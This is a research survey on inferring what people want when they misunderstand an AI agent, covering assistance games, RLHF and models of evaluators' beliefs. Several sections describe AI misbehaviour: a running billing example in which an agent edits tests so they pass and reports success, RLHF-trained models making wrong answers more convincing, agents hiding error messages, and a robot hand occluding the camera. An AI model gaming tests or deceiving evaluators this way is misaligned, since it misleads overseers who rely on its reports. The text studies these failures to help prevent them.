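Suppose a robot watches a person to learn whether it may walk on some grass, and at first considers both answers equally likely. If grass is forbidden, the person takes the pavement. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, but a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. When the person takes the pavement, a robot that assumes she is literal puts the probability that grass is forbidden at two-thirds, while a robot that assumes she is pedagogic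 becomes certain of it. If she was not trying to teach anything, that certainty is unjustified.

Milli and Dragan prove that this kind of mistake is never less costly than the opposite one. Write U for the payoff that the two share, H for the human and R for the robot, with 0 for literal and 1 for pedagogic:

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first step holds because the pedagogic robot responds best to a pedagogic person. The second holds because teaching a literal robot does at least as well as ignoring it, and the third because the literal robot responds best to a literal person. So on any task, a literal robot paired with a pedagogic person does at least as well as a pedagogic robot paired with a literal person.

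They then used data from an earlier experiment by Ho and colleagues, in which 60 online participants moved around a grid. The goal was worth 10 points, and each of three tile colours was either safe or deducted 2 points, giving eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned a bonus only for their own points. Others were told that a learner would see their route and that they would also earn the learner's points.

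As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot identified the reward less accurately from literal people than the literal robot did from people who were teaching. More surprisingly, the pedagogic robot did slightly worse than the literal one even with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. Only 70 per cent of these people fit the pedagogic model better than the literal one. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pedagogic robot was still ahead, so real people must have differed from the model in other ways too.

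Giving the robot a model that predicted people's routes better did not help. Milli and Dragan show why with nine invented observations of people with one of two wishes. One model makes the observed behaviour four times as likely as another does, but it is worse at inferring the wishes. It predicts behaviour well when the behaviour already makes the wish clear, and poorly when the behaviour is ambiguous. The paper has an error in one exponent that would reverse the result, but when the calculation is corrected, the better predictor gives the true wishes a probability of 0.125 and the worse one gives them 0.148.

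Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, defend the pedagogic robot, which they call pragmatic. They argue that a literal robot can leave a person unable to correct it. In their example, a person and a robot build one of two block shapes. The next block must go on the side for the first shape, but can go on the side or on top for the second. If the robot initially gives the first shape a probability b and the person places a block on the side, a literal robot's new probability is

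2b / (1 + b)

If b is 25 per cent, this comes to 40 per cent, and the robot builds the second shape. Whenever b is below a third, nothing the person does can make the robot build the first shape. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted the second shape would have done better to place the block on top, where even a literal robot would have understood her. It therefore takes a block on the side as a sign that she wants the first shape.

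This gives a person more control over the robot only if she knows how to use it. A literal person who wants the second shape will put the block on the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot may then build the wrong thing. The mathematics also assumes that both players know the robot's initial probabilities. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show what a person could achieve if she understood the robot correctly. Milli and Dragan show what can happen when the robot wrongly assumes that she is teaching.

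### Options the person never considered

A choice is evidence of what someone wants only relative to the options she rejected. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts because she doesn't notice a cheaper, larger packet with plainer packaging. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes bright packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

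False beliefs about an agent can have the same effect. If the billing programmer thinks the agent can't open the customer contract, she won't consider telling it to check the due dates there. An agent that assumes she considered and rejected this may conclude that she doesn't care what the contract says.

Freedman and colleagues tested such mistakes on four simulated 20 by 20 grids containing lava. A simulated person picked the best route from one set of options, and the robot inferred her reward as if she had chosen from a different set. Regret was how much less reward the robot earned than it would have by assuming the correct set. Negative regret means the mistake happened to help.

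| Did the person have the best option? | The set the robot assumed | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Only some of her options | 0.04 |
| Yes | All her options and others | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some of her options and others | −0.001 |
| No | All her options and others | 0.228 |
| No | Some of her options and others | 2.059 |

The median regret was 0 in every row, so most mistakes made no difference to what the robot did. The last row has a high average because regret was very high in a few cases, reaching 24.7. In one of these cases, the person could choose only between two bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot left the other bad route out of its comparison and included shorter routes with less lava that she couldn't take. Her choice was the worst of the routes it compared, so it concluded that she wanted long routes with a lot of lava.

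Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming too many options, since this makes the worst kind of error less likely. But the contract example belongs in the fourth row, where the robot assumes a larger set and still does worse on average. Designers who follow the advice reduce the danger but still need to know what the user thought possible. The simulated choice sets were mostly random, so the averages don't show how often real people's oversights would cause trouble.

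### Assistance games with more realistic tasks

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only for tiny problems. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) made the calculation exponentially easier by using the fact that the human player has all the information. The method also works for people who do not choose perfectly.

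In *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), an assistant helps a person build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan. There are more than 10^400 possible houses, whereas earlier studies had fewer than 20 possible goals. The assistant extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go, by predicting the person's goal and next action. It uses these predictions to plan its own moves.

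With a simulated builder, the assistant placed about a quarter of the house and reduced the builder's actions from 245 to 179. Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions than when they worked alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed that it often removed the remaining wrong blocks after they broke one or two.

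The assistant learned all this without an explicit model of what people believed about it. In the formal game, the person's next action depends only on the state of the building and her goal. Laidlaw and colleagues trained their model of the builder on 18 sessions with five people and combined it with planning. They found that the model predicted people better when it also had a memory of earlier events, which could capture some effects of what a builder expects from her helper. But half of the sessions had no helper, and in the other half the helper was an experienced human player. Any expectations reflected in the data are therefore about a skilled person, and people may expect something different from an AI.

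These results are the best evidence that an agent can help people without explicitly modeling how they see it. But mistakes are unusually easy to catch in this task. Unlike the billing programmer, who sees only that her tests pass, the builder sees each misplaced block and can correct it at once.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose extending the method to language models. Messages would be the actions, another language model would play the user, and a third would judge whether the task was done. For coding, the goal could be a set of tests, some of them hidden from the user. Hidden tests with the right due dates would penalise an agent for editing the visible ones, whatever the programmer believed about the agent. This would deal with the billing case during training, but only if somebody had written the hidden tests. The simulated user would also need realistic misconceptions so that the agent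 could practise dealing with them.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the players share a language from the start. The person and the assistant learn to coordinate over many rounds, and their average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The researchers prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. The person still has to follow a particular learning algorithm and know what each of the assistant's actions would be worth to her. The assistant has to see the reward after every round, which the billing agent could not do if the wrong dates were found months later.

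### One case worked both ways

Suppose a user wants her bedroom warm and tells a robot to press the left of two heating switches because she thinks it controls the bedroom. The left switch actually heats the study and the right one heats the bedroom, and the robot knows this. Assume that people name the switch they believe will do what they want 90 per cent of the time, and that the robot initially thinks she is equally likely to want either room warm.

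If the robot assumes that she knows the wiring, it assigns a 90 per cent probability to her wanting the study warm. When it instead uses her actual beliefs, the same rule applied to the same words gives a 90 per cent probability that she wants the bedroom warm.

The two approaches would agree if she understood the wiring or if the robot had strong evidence of her habits. If she wants the bedroom warm on 99 evenings out of 100, a robot that wrongly assumes she knows the wiring still gives the bedroom a probability of 92 per cent. Mechergui and Sreedharan accept that recovering the user's reward is enough when that reward leads to the same pattern of state visits in her model and in the agent's. Here it doesn't, because rewarding the left switch heats the bedroom in her model and the study in the robot's.

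A defender of assistance games can reply that the robot should be uncertain about her beliefs as well as her wishes. If it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that she has mixed up the switches, the probability that she wants the study warm falls from 90 to 74 per cent. At a 50 per cent chance, it can't infer anything from her instruction about which room she means, and it should ask. The framework then handles her mistake by adding one hidden variable, without a new theory.

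A human-aware critic can answer that anyone who adds this variable has accepted the critic's point, since the variable models how the user sees the agent. Adding it also changes the original game, whose best joint strategy assumes a person who knows how the switches work. Someone with a false belief about them can't follow that strategy, so the robot has to find its best response to a fallible person instead, as AssistanceZero does with its model of the builder. Assistance games can therefore include the user's false beliefs, but only if designers put them into the model of the person. Neither inverse reward design nor AssistanceZero does so explicitly.

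The remaining disagreement is about whether modelling the user's beliefs about the agent helps enough to justify the added complexity. A robot that wrongly infers that the user has mixed up the switches will heat the wrong room for someone who gave a correct instruction. Milli and Dragan's results are a reason for caution, because their more sophisticated robot did no better with real people, and this was because it modelled them badly. They studied whether people were teaching, not what people thought the robot could do, so their results don't show that human-aware methods would fail in the same way. Modelling the user's beliefs is most likely to help when the agent has specific evidence of a misunderstanding and little other evidence of what the user wants.

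## Interpreting feedback when the evaluator misjudges what the agent did

People also guide AI systems by judging what the systems have done. The person judging often sees only part of the agent's work and fills in the rest from what she believes about the agent. Her judgement can therefore be wrong, although it ought to be more reliable than an instruction because she can look at a result instead of predicting it. For example, the billing programmer sees three passing tests and approves a repair that the agent never made.

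Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such judgements to train AI systems. A reward model learns to predict which behaviour people will prefer, and the agent learns to behave in ways that the reward model scores highly. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people to compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, and needed feedback on less than 1 per cent of that behaviour. Developers have since used versions of the method to train ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Because the reward model also scores the behaviour that people never look at, a mistake that evaluators make regularly can affect much more than the examples they saw.

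OpenAI's 2017 blog post *Learning from human preferences* describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping the object. The evaluators approved, and training reinforced the wrong behaviour. Their approval was still good evidence that they wanted the robot to grasp the object, because that is what they believed they were seeing.

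OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture as visual cues. The other response is to leave the picture unchanged and attribute the approval to the behaviour the evaluators believed they saw, which requires the agent to model their beliefs.

### Training that makes errors harder to spot

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF has a similar effect on language models. They trained small models on two tasks. One was to read a long passage, choose between two answers to a question about it and argue for the choice. The other was to write short programs. People then judged whether each output was correct, without knowing whether it came from the model before or after RLHF. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each question. Ten students who knew the programming language had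 ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests.

RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but it made people approve their work more often.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
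| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs, simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The last column covers only the questions and problems that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. The evaluators remained careful. They used the full three minutes for each question both times, and they spent slightly longer on the post-RLHF programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. But after RLHF, the model's arguments for its wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its faulty programs were also harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote, whereas the earlier ones usually failed the first test.

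The programming result is less surprising given how Wen and colleagues rewarded the programs. They did not have enough human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest available tests. They had found that evaluators also relied on a few simple tests, and this reward agreed with people's judgements almost as well as people agreed with each other. The substitute was reasonable, but it meant that training directly targeted the evaluators' weakness. The chatbot preferences are closer to normal practice, because they came from a large public dataset of people's choices between replies.

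The models are now old, and people with more time might do better, but the cause is fairly clear. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people much less often when they were wrong.

### When the evaluator sees only part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what RLHF learns from evaluators who see only part of what happened. In one example, an agent installs software and the evaluator sees only a log. The agent can use a command that hides error messages. If a program doesn't appear in the log, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error.

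In a hypothetical example, an installation succeeds half the time. The evaluator gives 6 points for success, −5 for failure and 0 for no attempt, and deducts 1 point if the agent hides errors. When the log is empty, she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it hides a failure, so she values an empty log at 0.1 × (−6), or −0.6. When she sees a successful installation, she assumes the agent was not hiding errors.

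| What the agent does | True average value | Average value as it looks to her |
|---|---|---|
| Tries, and shows errors | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−5) = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tries, and hides errors | 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−6) = −0.5 | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−0.6) = 2.7 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −0.6 |

RLHF trains the agent to maximise the last column, so the agent learns to hide errors, the worst of the three options. Showing errors would look best to her only if, on seeing an empty log, she thought the chance of a hidden failure was more than five in six.

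The evaluator's figure of 10 per cent is a belief about how the agent behaves, so her model of the agent affects her feedback just as it affects her instructions. Lang and colleagues show that the true and apparent values would agree on average if she knew exactly how the agent chose its actions and reasoned perfectly about what she saw.

They also prove that such failures take one or both of two forms. The agent may cause people to overestimate its work in order to look better, which they call deceptive inflation. It may also give up some real value to stop people underestimating its work, which they call overjustification. Their example is a doctoral student who spends the whole of a weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps. The proof starts from a simple equation:

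apparent value − true value = average overestimate − average underestimate

If training produces a policy that looks better than the best one but is actually worse, the trained policy must have a higher average overestimate than the best policy, a lower average underestimate, or both. In the installation example, hiding errors raises the overestimate from 0 to 3.2. The result assumes that the same behaviour always produces the same view, and it does not show whether the agent intends to deceive anyone.

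Lang and colleagues then correct the formula that RLHF uses to interpret comparisons. The standard formula assumes that the evaluator makes a noisily rational choice based on the true value of each behaviour, whereas the corrected one uses the value she expects given what she saw. In four simulated settings, the standard method never found the best policy, and the corrected method found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck, because the feedback did not contain enough information to guarantee it.

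The failure in the installation example occurs because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was hiding errors. The feedback therefore reveals only an average of the two outcomes' values, and even an agent that knows the evaluator's beliefs perfectly can't separate them. Lang and colleagues prove that when the feedback contains enough information, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. They used only simulated evaluators and gave the corrected method those evaluators' exact beliefs.

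### Judging unfinished work

An evaluator can see everything in a clip and still base her choice on what she expects the agent to do next. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, illustrate this with a robot looking for treasure. To use invented numbers, suppose the robot is in the second cell of a seven-cell corridor and treasure worth 10 points is in the seventh. Each step subtracts 1 point. In clip A the robot moves one step left, and in clip B it moves two steps right.

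Some people might believe that a robot leaving the left end of the corridor reappears at the right end. Each person's score for a clip is the penalty so far plus the value she expects from the rest of the journey.

| What she believes | Score for clip A | Score for clip B |
|---|---|---|
| The corridor is closed at both ends | −1 + 4 = 3 | −2 + 7 = 5 |
| The left end leads to the right end | −1 + 9 = 8 | −2 + 7 = 5 |

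The two people want the same thing but choose different clips. A method that counts only what happens within each clip would predict that both prefer A, because A has the smaller penalty. Another existing method assumes that the person's beliefs about the corridor are correct. If she chose A when the corridor was closed, this method would infer that she wants the robot to be at the left end.

Marklund and Van Roy's method uses people's choices to estimate both the reward for what happens in a clip and the value they place on the state where it ends. False expectations about the future affect only the second estimate, which the agent can then ignore. Marklund and Van Roy prove that, with enough comparisons, the method can learn a reward that matches the person's long-term preferences, even if her expectations are wrong. The proof assumes that she expects the effects of any clip to wear off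 eventually, so it doesn't directly cover someone who thinks one deleted file will cause losses forever.

In a test on a 5 by 5 grid, two simulated people wanted the robot to reach the same corner, but one of them thought it could pass through a wall and come out on the other side. The method recovered the same reward from both, but it took about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for 25 cells. It learned faster when both clips in each pair ended in the same state, because the person's expectations about the future then cancelled out. Designers could use such pairs without modelling anyone's beliefs.

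The method assumes that people correctly perceive what happens during the clip. It would not help with the robot hand, because the evaluators were wrong about what they were watching.

### Human belief models

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, model what an evaluator believes has already happened. They assume that she thinks in terms of features, such as "the tests pass" or "the due dates are right". Earlier work by Lang and colleagues represented her beliefs as probabilities over complete sequences of states, but people reviewing a coding agent's work don't think that way.

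Their human belief model has four parts:

- The features that matter to the evaluator.
- The ontology, which records how strongly each feature is really present in each possible behaviour.
- The feature beliefs, which record how strongly she thinks each feature is present, given what she has seen.
- The set of reward weights that the agent considers possible. A weight measures how much she likes or dislikes a feature.

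The true value of a behaviour is the sum of its real features, each multiplied by its weight. Her feedback is the same sum using the features she believes are present:

true values = Λ × w

feedback = E × w

The list of weights is w. The matrix Λ has a row of real features for each behaviour, and E has a row of believed features for each thing the evaluator has seen. The agent knows everything except the weights. It looks for weights that explain her feedback, then uses them with the real features to work out what each behaviour is worth to her.

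The model allows the evaluator's beliefs to be wrong even if she has seen everything, so it covers Wen and colleagues' evaluators, who could read every line of an incorrect program and still think it was correct.

In the billing case, suppose the programmer gives no credit for passing tests and 10 points for correct due dates. She reviews two runs in which the tests pass. In run A, the agent edited the tests, but she believes that the due dates are right. In run B, the agent repaired the code, but she misreads an invoice and believes that the dates are wrong. She gives run A 10 points and run B none. With "tests pass" in the first column and "dates right" in the second, her feedback is:

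```
        believed        weights      feedback

run A   [ 1   1 ]       [ w₁ ]       [ 10 ]
run B   [ 1   0 ]   ×   [ w₂ ]   =   [  0 ]
```

The second row gives w₁ = 0, and the first then gives w₂ = 10. The agent can combine these weights with what really happened:

```
        actual          weights      true value

run A   [ 1   0 ]       [  0 ]       [  0 ]
run B   [ 1   1 ]   ×   [ 10 ]   =   [ 10 ]
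```

Both of her judgements were wrong, but together they show exactly what she wants. An agent that assumed she had understood both runs would find w₁ = 10 and w₂ = −10, and conclude that she likes passing tests and dislikes correct due dates.

### What the feedback leaves undecided

Now suppose the programmer never misreads an invoice and always takes passing tests as proof that the due dates are right. She gives run A 10 points as before. In run C, the tests fail, she believes that the dates are wrong, and she gives no points:

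```
        believed        weights      feedback

run A   [ 1   1 ]       [ w₁ ]       [ 10 ]
run C   [ 0   0 ]   ×   [ w₂ ]   =   [  0 ]
```

The agent learns only that the two weights add up to 10. She might care only about the dates, only about the tests, or about both. Editing the tests is worth w₁, so it could be worth anything. More reviews of the same kind would not help, because the two features always appear together in her beliefs.

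Lang and Forré describe exactly what remains unknown in such cases. Suppose w is the evaluator's true list of weights and w′ is another list that explains all her feedback. Then E × w′ = E × w. If n is the difference between the two lists, it follows that

E × n = 0

The difference n doesn't affect the feedback, but it changes the inferred values of the behaviours by Λ × n. Conversely, adding any such n to the true weights gives other weights that fit the feedback, provided the agent considers them possible. The ambiguity therefore consists of all changes Λ × n for which n doesn't affect the feedback. In the second billing example, n can be any multiple of (1, −1). Adding it changes the inferred value of edited tests but leaves the value of a proper repair at 10.

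A human belief model is complete if the ambiguity vanishes. Every n that leaves the feedback unchanged must then also leave the value of every possible behaviour unchanged:

if E × n = 0, then Λ × n = 0

The agent doesn't always need to know the weights for this. Suppose it really can't edit the tests, so they pass only when the dates are right. The programmer's feedback still doesn't reveal whether she cares about passing tests or correct dates, but the agent can't produce one without the other. The model is therefore complete, and her habit of trusting the tests does no harm. As with a misaligned goal, whether a false belief causes trouble depends on what the agent can do.

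A sufficient condition for the model to be complete is that the real features of every possible behaviour are a weighted sum of feature combinations that the evaluator has at some point believed she saw. In the first example, the real features of run A were (1, 0), which matched her beliefs about run B. In the second, no weighted sum of (1, 1) and (0, 0) gives (1, 0).

Lang and Forré give a similar example with security flaws in code. An evaluator reviews four pieces of code and misses the flaw in one of them. Since she never believes that a flaw is present, her feedback is compatible with a reward that favours flaws. One more example in which she notices a flaw is enough to rule out that reward. The agent can therefore learn what she values even if she misses many flaws, as long as she sometimes notices one and the agent knows which ones she noticed. It can't tell this from her scores, because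 they depend on both her values and her beliefs.

### Replacing an exact model with a broader one

Nobody can list all the features a real evaluator uses. Lang and Forré therefore relax the requirement with an idea they call covering. A belief model covers the evaluator's true model if, for any weights in the true model, it has possible weights that give the same value to every behaviour and the same feedback for everything she sees.

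Suppose the programmer thinks about the share of the three due dates that are right, while the agent has a separate feature for each date. The agent's model covers the programmer's if her feature is the average of its three features, both in reality and in her beliefs. Giving her feature a weight of 10 is then the same as giving each date a weight of 10/3, so the agent doesn't need to be told that she thinks in terms of shares.

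If the covering model is complete, the agent can use it to recover the true values exactly, but a broader model needs more evidence. The agent's version also allows for the possibility that the programmer cares about the first date but not the others, and her feedback has to rule this out. Lang and Forré prove that a covering model always leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one. Designers can make up for this by limiting the weights the agent considers possible, for instance by telling it that all three dates matter equally.

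Their most detailed example uses this kind of knowledge. A hand starts in one corner of a 2 by 2 grid, diagonally opposite a fixed button, and takes three actions, each a move or a press. The evaluator wants it to press while it is over the button. She watches from below, so she can tell left from right but not top from bottom. She sees every press but not the instructions to move, and she considers all behaviours that fit her view equally likely.

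Pressing empty space beside the button looks the same from below whether the hand is in the top row or the bottom row. If the agent's model gives every situation its own weight, it could assign a reward of 5 points to this press in the top row and −5 in the bottom row, and the two would cancel out in the evaluator's feedback. Her feedback therefore can't rule out this reward, and an agent that adopted it might press empty space instead of the button.

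The orientation of the grid doesn't matter to the evaluator. If the agent knows this, mirror-image situations must have the same weight. It also knows that only presses can earn a reward, which leaves three unknown weights: for pressing when the hand is diagonal to the button, beside it or over it. The agent can then work them out in order:

1. If the hand presses immediately, it must be diagonal to the button, so the feedback gives the first weight.
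2. If it presses one step later and still appears to one side, it may be diagonal to the button or beside it. The agent already knows the first weight, so the feedback gives the second.
3. When it presses with the hand and button apparently in line, the feedback gives the weight for pressing the button.

The ambiguity disappears even though the evaluator's view is no better than before. However, this example is unusually convenient because the evaluator's beliefs follow a simple rule that the agent knows.

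### Building a belief model from foundation models

For real tasks, Lang and Forré propose using foundation models, which are large AI systems trained on broad data and adaptable to many purposes. A foundation model represents its input internally as a long list of numbers, and earlier research suggests that weighted sums of these numbers often correspond to concepts people recognise. The numbers could therefore serve as the features of a covering model.

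In the first stage, the designers give a foundation model what the evaluator saw and look for weights on the model's internal numbers that predict her feedback. In the second stage, they give the model a record of everything the agent did and apply the same weights to find the true value of the agent's behavior. In the billing case, the first stage would use the agent's report and the test results, and the second would also include the changes to the test files.

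The internal numbers in the first stage must reflect the evaluator's mistakes, which Lang and Forré consider the most speculative part of the plan. They suggest three ways to achieve this:

- If the evaluator's only problem is missing information, the same foundation model can read exactly what she saw.
- If the foundation model understands more than she does, a prompt could tell it to think like a typical human evaluator. It might then answer like one while its internal numbers still reflected the truth.
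- An earlier, less capable version of the foundation model might miss the same things she does.

Only the first option seems ready to test, and it fits the billing case well. It still can't supply information missing from the feedback. If the programmer never sees a report in which the tests pass but the dates are wrong, the weights might attach to either feature, and the second stage could favour edited tests.

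*Modeling Human Beliefs* contains no experiments, so we don't know whether any of these options works. Its main theory also assumes that evaluators can state the value of what they see as a number, whereas RLHF usually asks them to compare two behaviours. Comparisons reveal only differences in value. In the first billing example, comparing runs A and B would show that correct dates are worth 10 points, but nothing about the value of passing tests. Lang and Forré extend the theory to comparisons when the features of every behaviour add up to the same total, and so do the features of every observation. The internal numbers of foundation models don't normally meet this condition.

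### Giving evaluators a better view

The white lines in the robot experiment required no theory of the evaluators' mistakes. In the billing case, a similar remedy would be for every report to list any test files the agent changed. The programmer would then know what she was approving, and the standard interpretation of her feedback would be correct. Lang and colleagues mention two options that apply more generally. Designers could combine many quick judgements based on a partial view with a few slower ones based on a full inspection, or let evaluators ask the agent about what they did not see.

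More information helps only if the evaluator can use it. Wen and colleagues' evaluators could read and run the programs, and most of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched their agents work. AI systems can help people check. Lang and Forré cite research in which a language model's criticism helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed in summaries, and studies in which training AI debaters to be persuasive made people better at identifying the truth. But an evaluator who relies on an AI critic has to decide whether to trust it.

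In the second billing example, the only remedy is to give the programmer a better view of what the agent did. Her feedback doesn't show whether she cares about the tests or the dates, and neither a perfect model of her beliefs nor a hundred more ordinary reports would settle the question. Designers can still use the model to choose what to show her. The difference (1, −1) means that she needs to judge just one run in which she can see that the tests pass and the dates are wrong.

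If designers know exactly what an evaluator has missed, it is usually simpler to show her than to correct for her mistake. Modelling her beliefs is more useful for feedback already collected and for work too long or difficult for her to check. But when the work is difficult, designers may be no better than she is at telling what happened, so they will also find it hard to confirm that their model of her mistakes is right.

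## Learning what a user believes about the agent

In their basic forms, goal alignment, expectation alignment and human belief models all take the user's beliefs as given. Mechergui and Sreedharan suggest that an agent could first learn the user's model from her behaviour, using methods published in 2018 and 2020. A coding agent would have to do something similar when it meets a new user.

An agent can learn what a user believes about it from the user's behavior only if those beliefs affect that behavior. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested whether they do with 211 participants, nearly all from Arizona State University. Participants helped a character called Elfie plan a route past cliffs to a cookie. The researchers told a random subset that the ground was stable and the rest that it was slippery near the edges.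 Participants rated how likely Elfie was to slip, then gave three kinds of feedback: choosing between routes, dragging a route into a new shape, and placing obstacles to make Elfie replan.

All participants had the same goal, but the instructions changed their feedback, and a statistical analysis traced this to their beliefs about slipping. The result held for all three kinds of feedback. A system designed on the assumption that everyone understood the ground could therefore mistake fear of a safe shortcut for a preference for long routes. The researchers tried not to tell participants what to do, but one message began with "Relax" and the other with "BE CAREFUL!", so some participants may have treated these as hints about what feedback to give. The beliefs also concerned the ground, not Elfie's abilities.

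### Watching people pursue a known goal

Researchers who infer goals from behaviour usually assume that the person understands her situation. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, did the reverse. They gave people known goals and used their mistakes to work out how they thought a system responded to its controls. The method has four steps:

1. The person attempts several tasks whose rewards the algorithm knows.
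2. The algorithm picks some beliefs she might hold and calculates how good each action would look to someone who held them.
3. It uses the noisy-rational formula to calculate how likely such a person would be to act as she did.
4. It adjusts the beliefs until her actions become as likely as possible.

The second step uses the same reasoning as a Markov decision process, but with her expectations in place of the facts:

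value of an action = reward she expects + γ × value of the state she expects next

Observing a user on one task is not enough to infer what she believes each button does. If she always steers towards the same target, the belief that every button leads there explains everything she does. Reddy and colleagues therefore used several tasks, and sometimes also assumed that people's beliefs resemble reality. In a simulated 7 by 7 grid, the estimates improved as the number of tasks grew. They were much better when the simulated user had mixed up the buttons in the same way everywhere than when her confusion varied from place to place.

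Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each played 45 rounds with help and 45 without. The algorithm searched for game physics under which the players' unassisted moves would have made more sense, and it chose a slower game. The assistant used this slower version to work out where a player expected each key press to take the craft, then chose the action that would come closest to the expected result in the real game.

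With help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less (p < 0.0001 for both). On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

This is good evidence that the estimate was useful, but weaker evidence that it matched what the players believed. The assistance also cut the craft's average speed by 30 per cent, which might have helped players regardless of their beliefs, and Reddy and colleagues did not compare it with just slowing the craft down. They acknowledge that people who understand a system perfectly may still plan with a simplified version of it because the real one is too hard to calculate.

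### Inferring beliefs and wishes together

An agent usually doesn't know its user's goal, since that is what it is trying to find out. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, estimated people's wishes and their beliefs about a robot at the same time, from ratings of the robot's behaviour. They assume that a person works out how she would expect the robot to act and gives a higher rating the closer it comes to that:

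predicted rating = highest rating × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here p₁ is the probability she would have given to the robot's first action, p₂ to its second, and so on. If the highest rating is 5 and the probabilities of two actions are 0.9 and 0.4, the predicted rating is 5 × 0.6, or 3. The 0.4 could mean that she dislikes what the second action achieves, or that she is wrong about what it achieves. The algorithm samples many combinations of wishes and beliefs and moves towards those that predict her ratings best.

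In one simulation, the user thought that the robot's "up" and "down" actions were swapped. When the algorithm accounted for this mistake, the error in the inferred rewards was 12.2, compared with 26.7 when it assumed that she understood the robot. The version that ignored her mistake moved towards the opposite of her real preferences.

Gong and Zhang then recruited people online to rate seven demonstrations of a robot fetching coffee. In the rain, the robot could use an umbrella to stay dry, but it might then spill the coffee. One group saw a humanoid robot and the other a plainer mobile robot. After removing careless or hurried responses, the researchers had 12 people in each group. Before watching, the participants answered two questions on a scale from 1 to 5:

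| Question | Mobile robot | Humanoid robot |
|---|---|---|
| How much more likely is a spill with the umbrella? | 2.92 | 3.58 |
| How much do you care about the robot getting wet? | 2.83 | 3.67 |

From the ratings alone, the algorithm inferred that people cared more about the humanoid getting wet, which matched what they had said. The version that assumed people's beliefs were correct inferred the opposite.

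This result is preliminary because the study had so few participants. Their beliefs were false only because the researchers had decided that the humanoid would spill less, which nobody could have known from its appearance. But new users of real systems often have to guess a system's abilities from how it looks, too.

### One instruction with two explanations

Gong and Zhang acknowledge that different combinations of wishes and beliefs can explain the same ratings. The user who told a robot to press the left of two heating switches shows why. The left switch heats the study and the right one heats the bedroom. Suppose the robot thinks she is equally likely to want either room warm, and equally likely to understand the switches or have them mixed up. As before, people name the switch they believe will heat the room they want 90 per cent of the time.

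| What she wants and believes | Before she speaks | Chance that she says "left" | After she says "left" | After the next morning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study, understands the switches | 25% | 90% | 45% | 9% |
| Study, has them mixed up | 25% | 10% | 5% | 9% |
| Bedroom, understands the switches | 25% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| Bedroom, has them mixed up | 25% | 90% | 45% | 81% |

After she says "left", a true belief with one goal and a false belief with another are equally likely. If she wanted the same room every evening, the two would still be equally likely after she had said "left" a hundred times.

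The next morning, she says she is cold in the study and tells the robot to press the right switch. This time the robot knows her goal. Someone who understood the switches would give this instruction 10 per cent of the time, and someone who had them mixed up would give it 90 per cent of the time. The robot multiplies each row by the matching figure and rescales the results so they add up to 100 per cent. It can then be 82 per cent sure that she wanted the bedroom warm the evening before.

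### Why behaviour and simplicity are not enough

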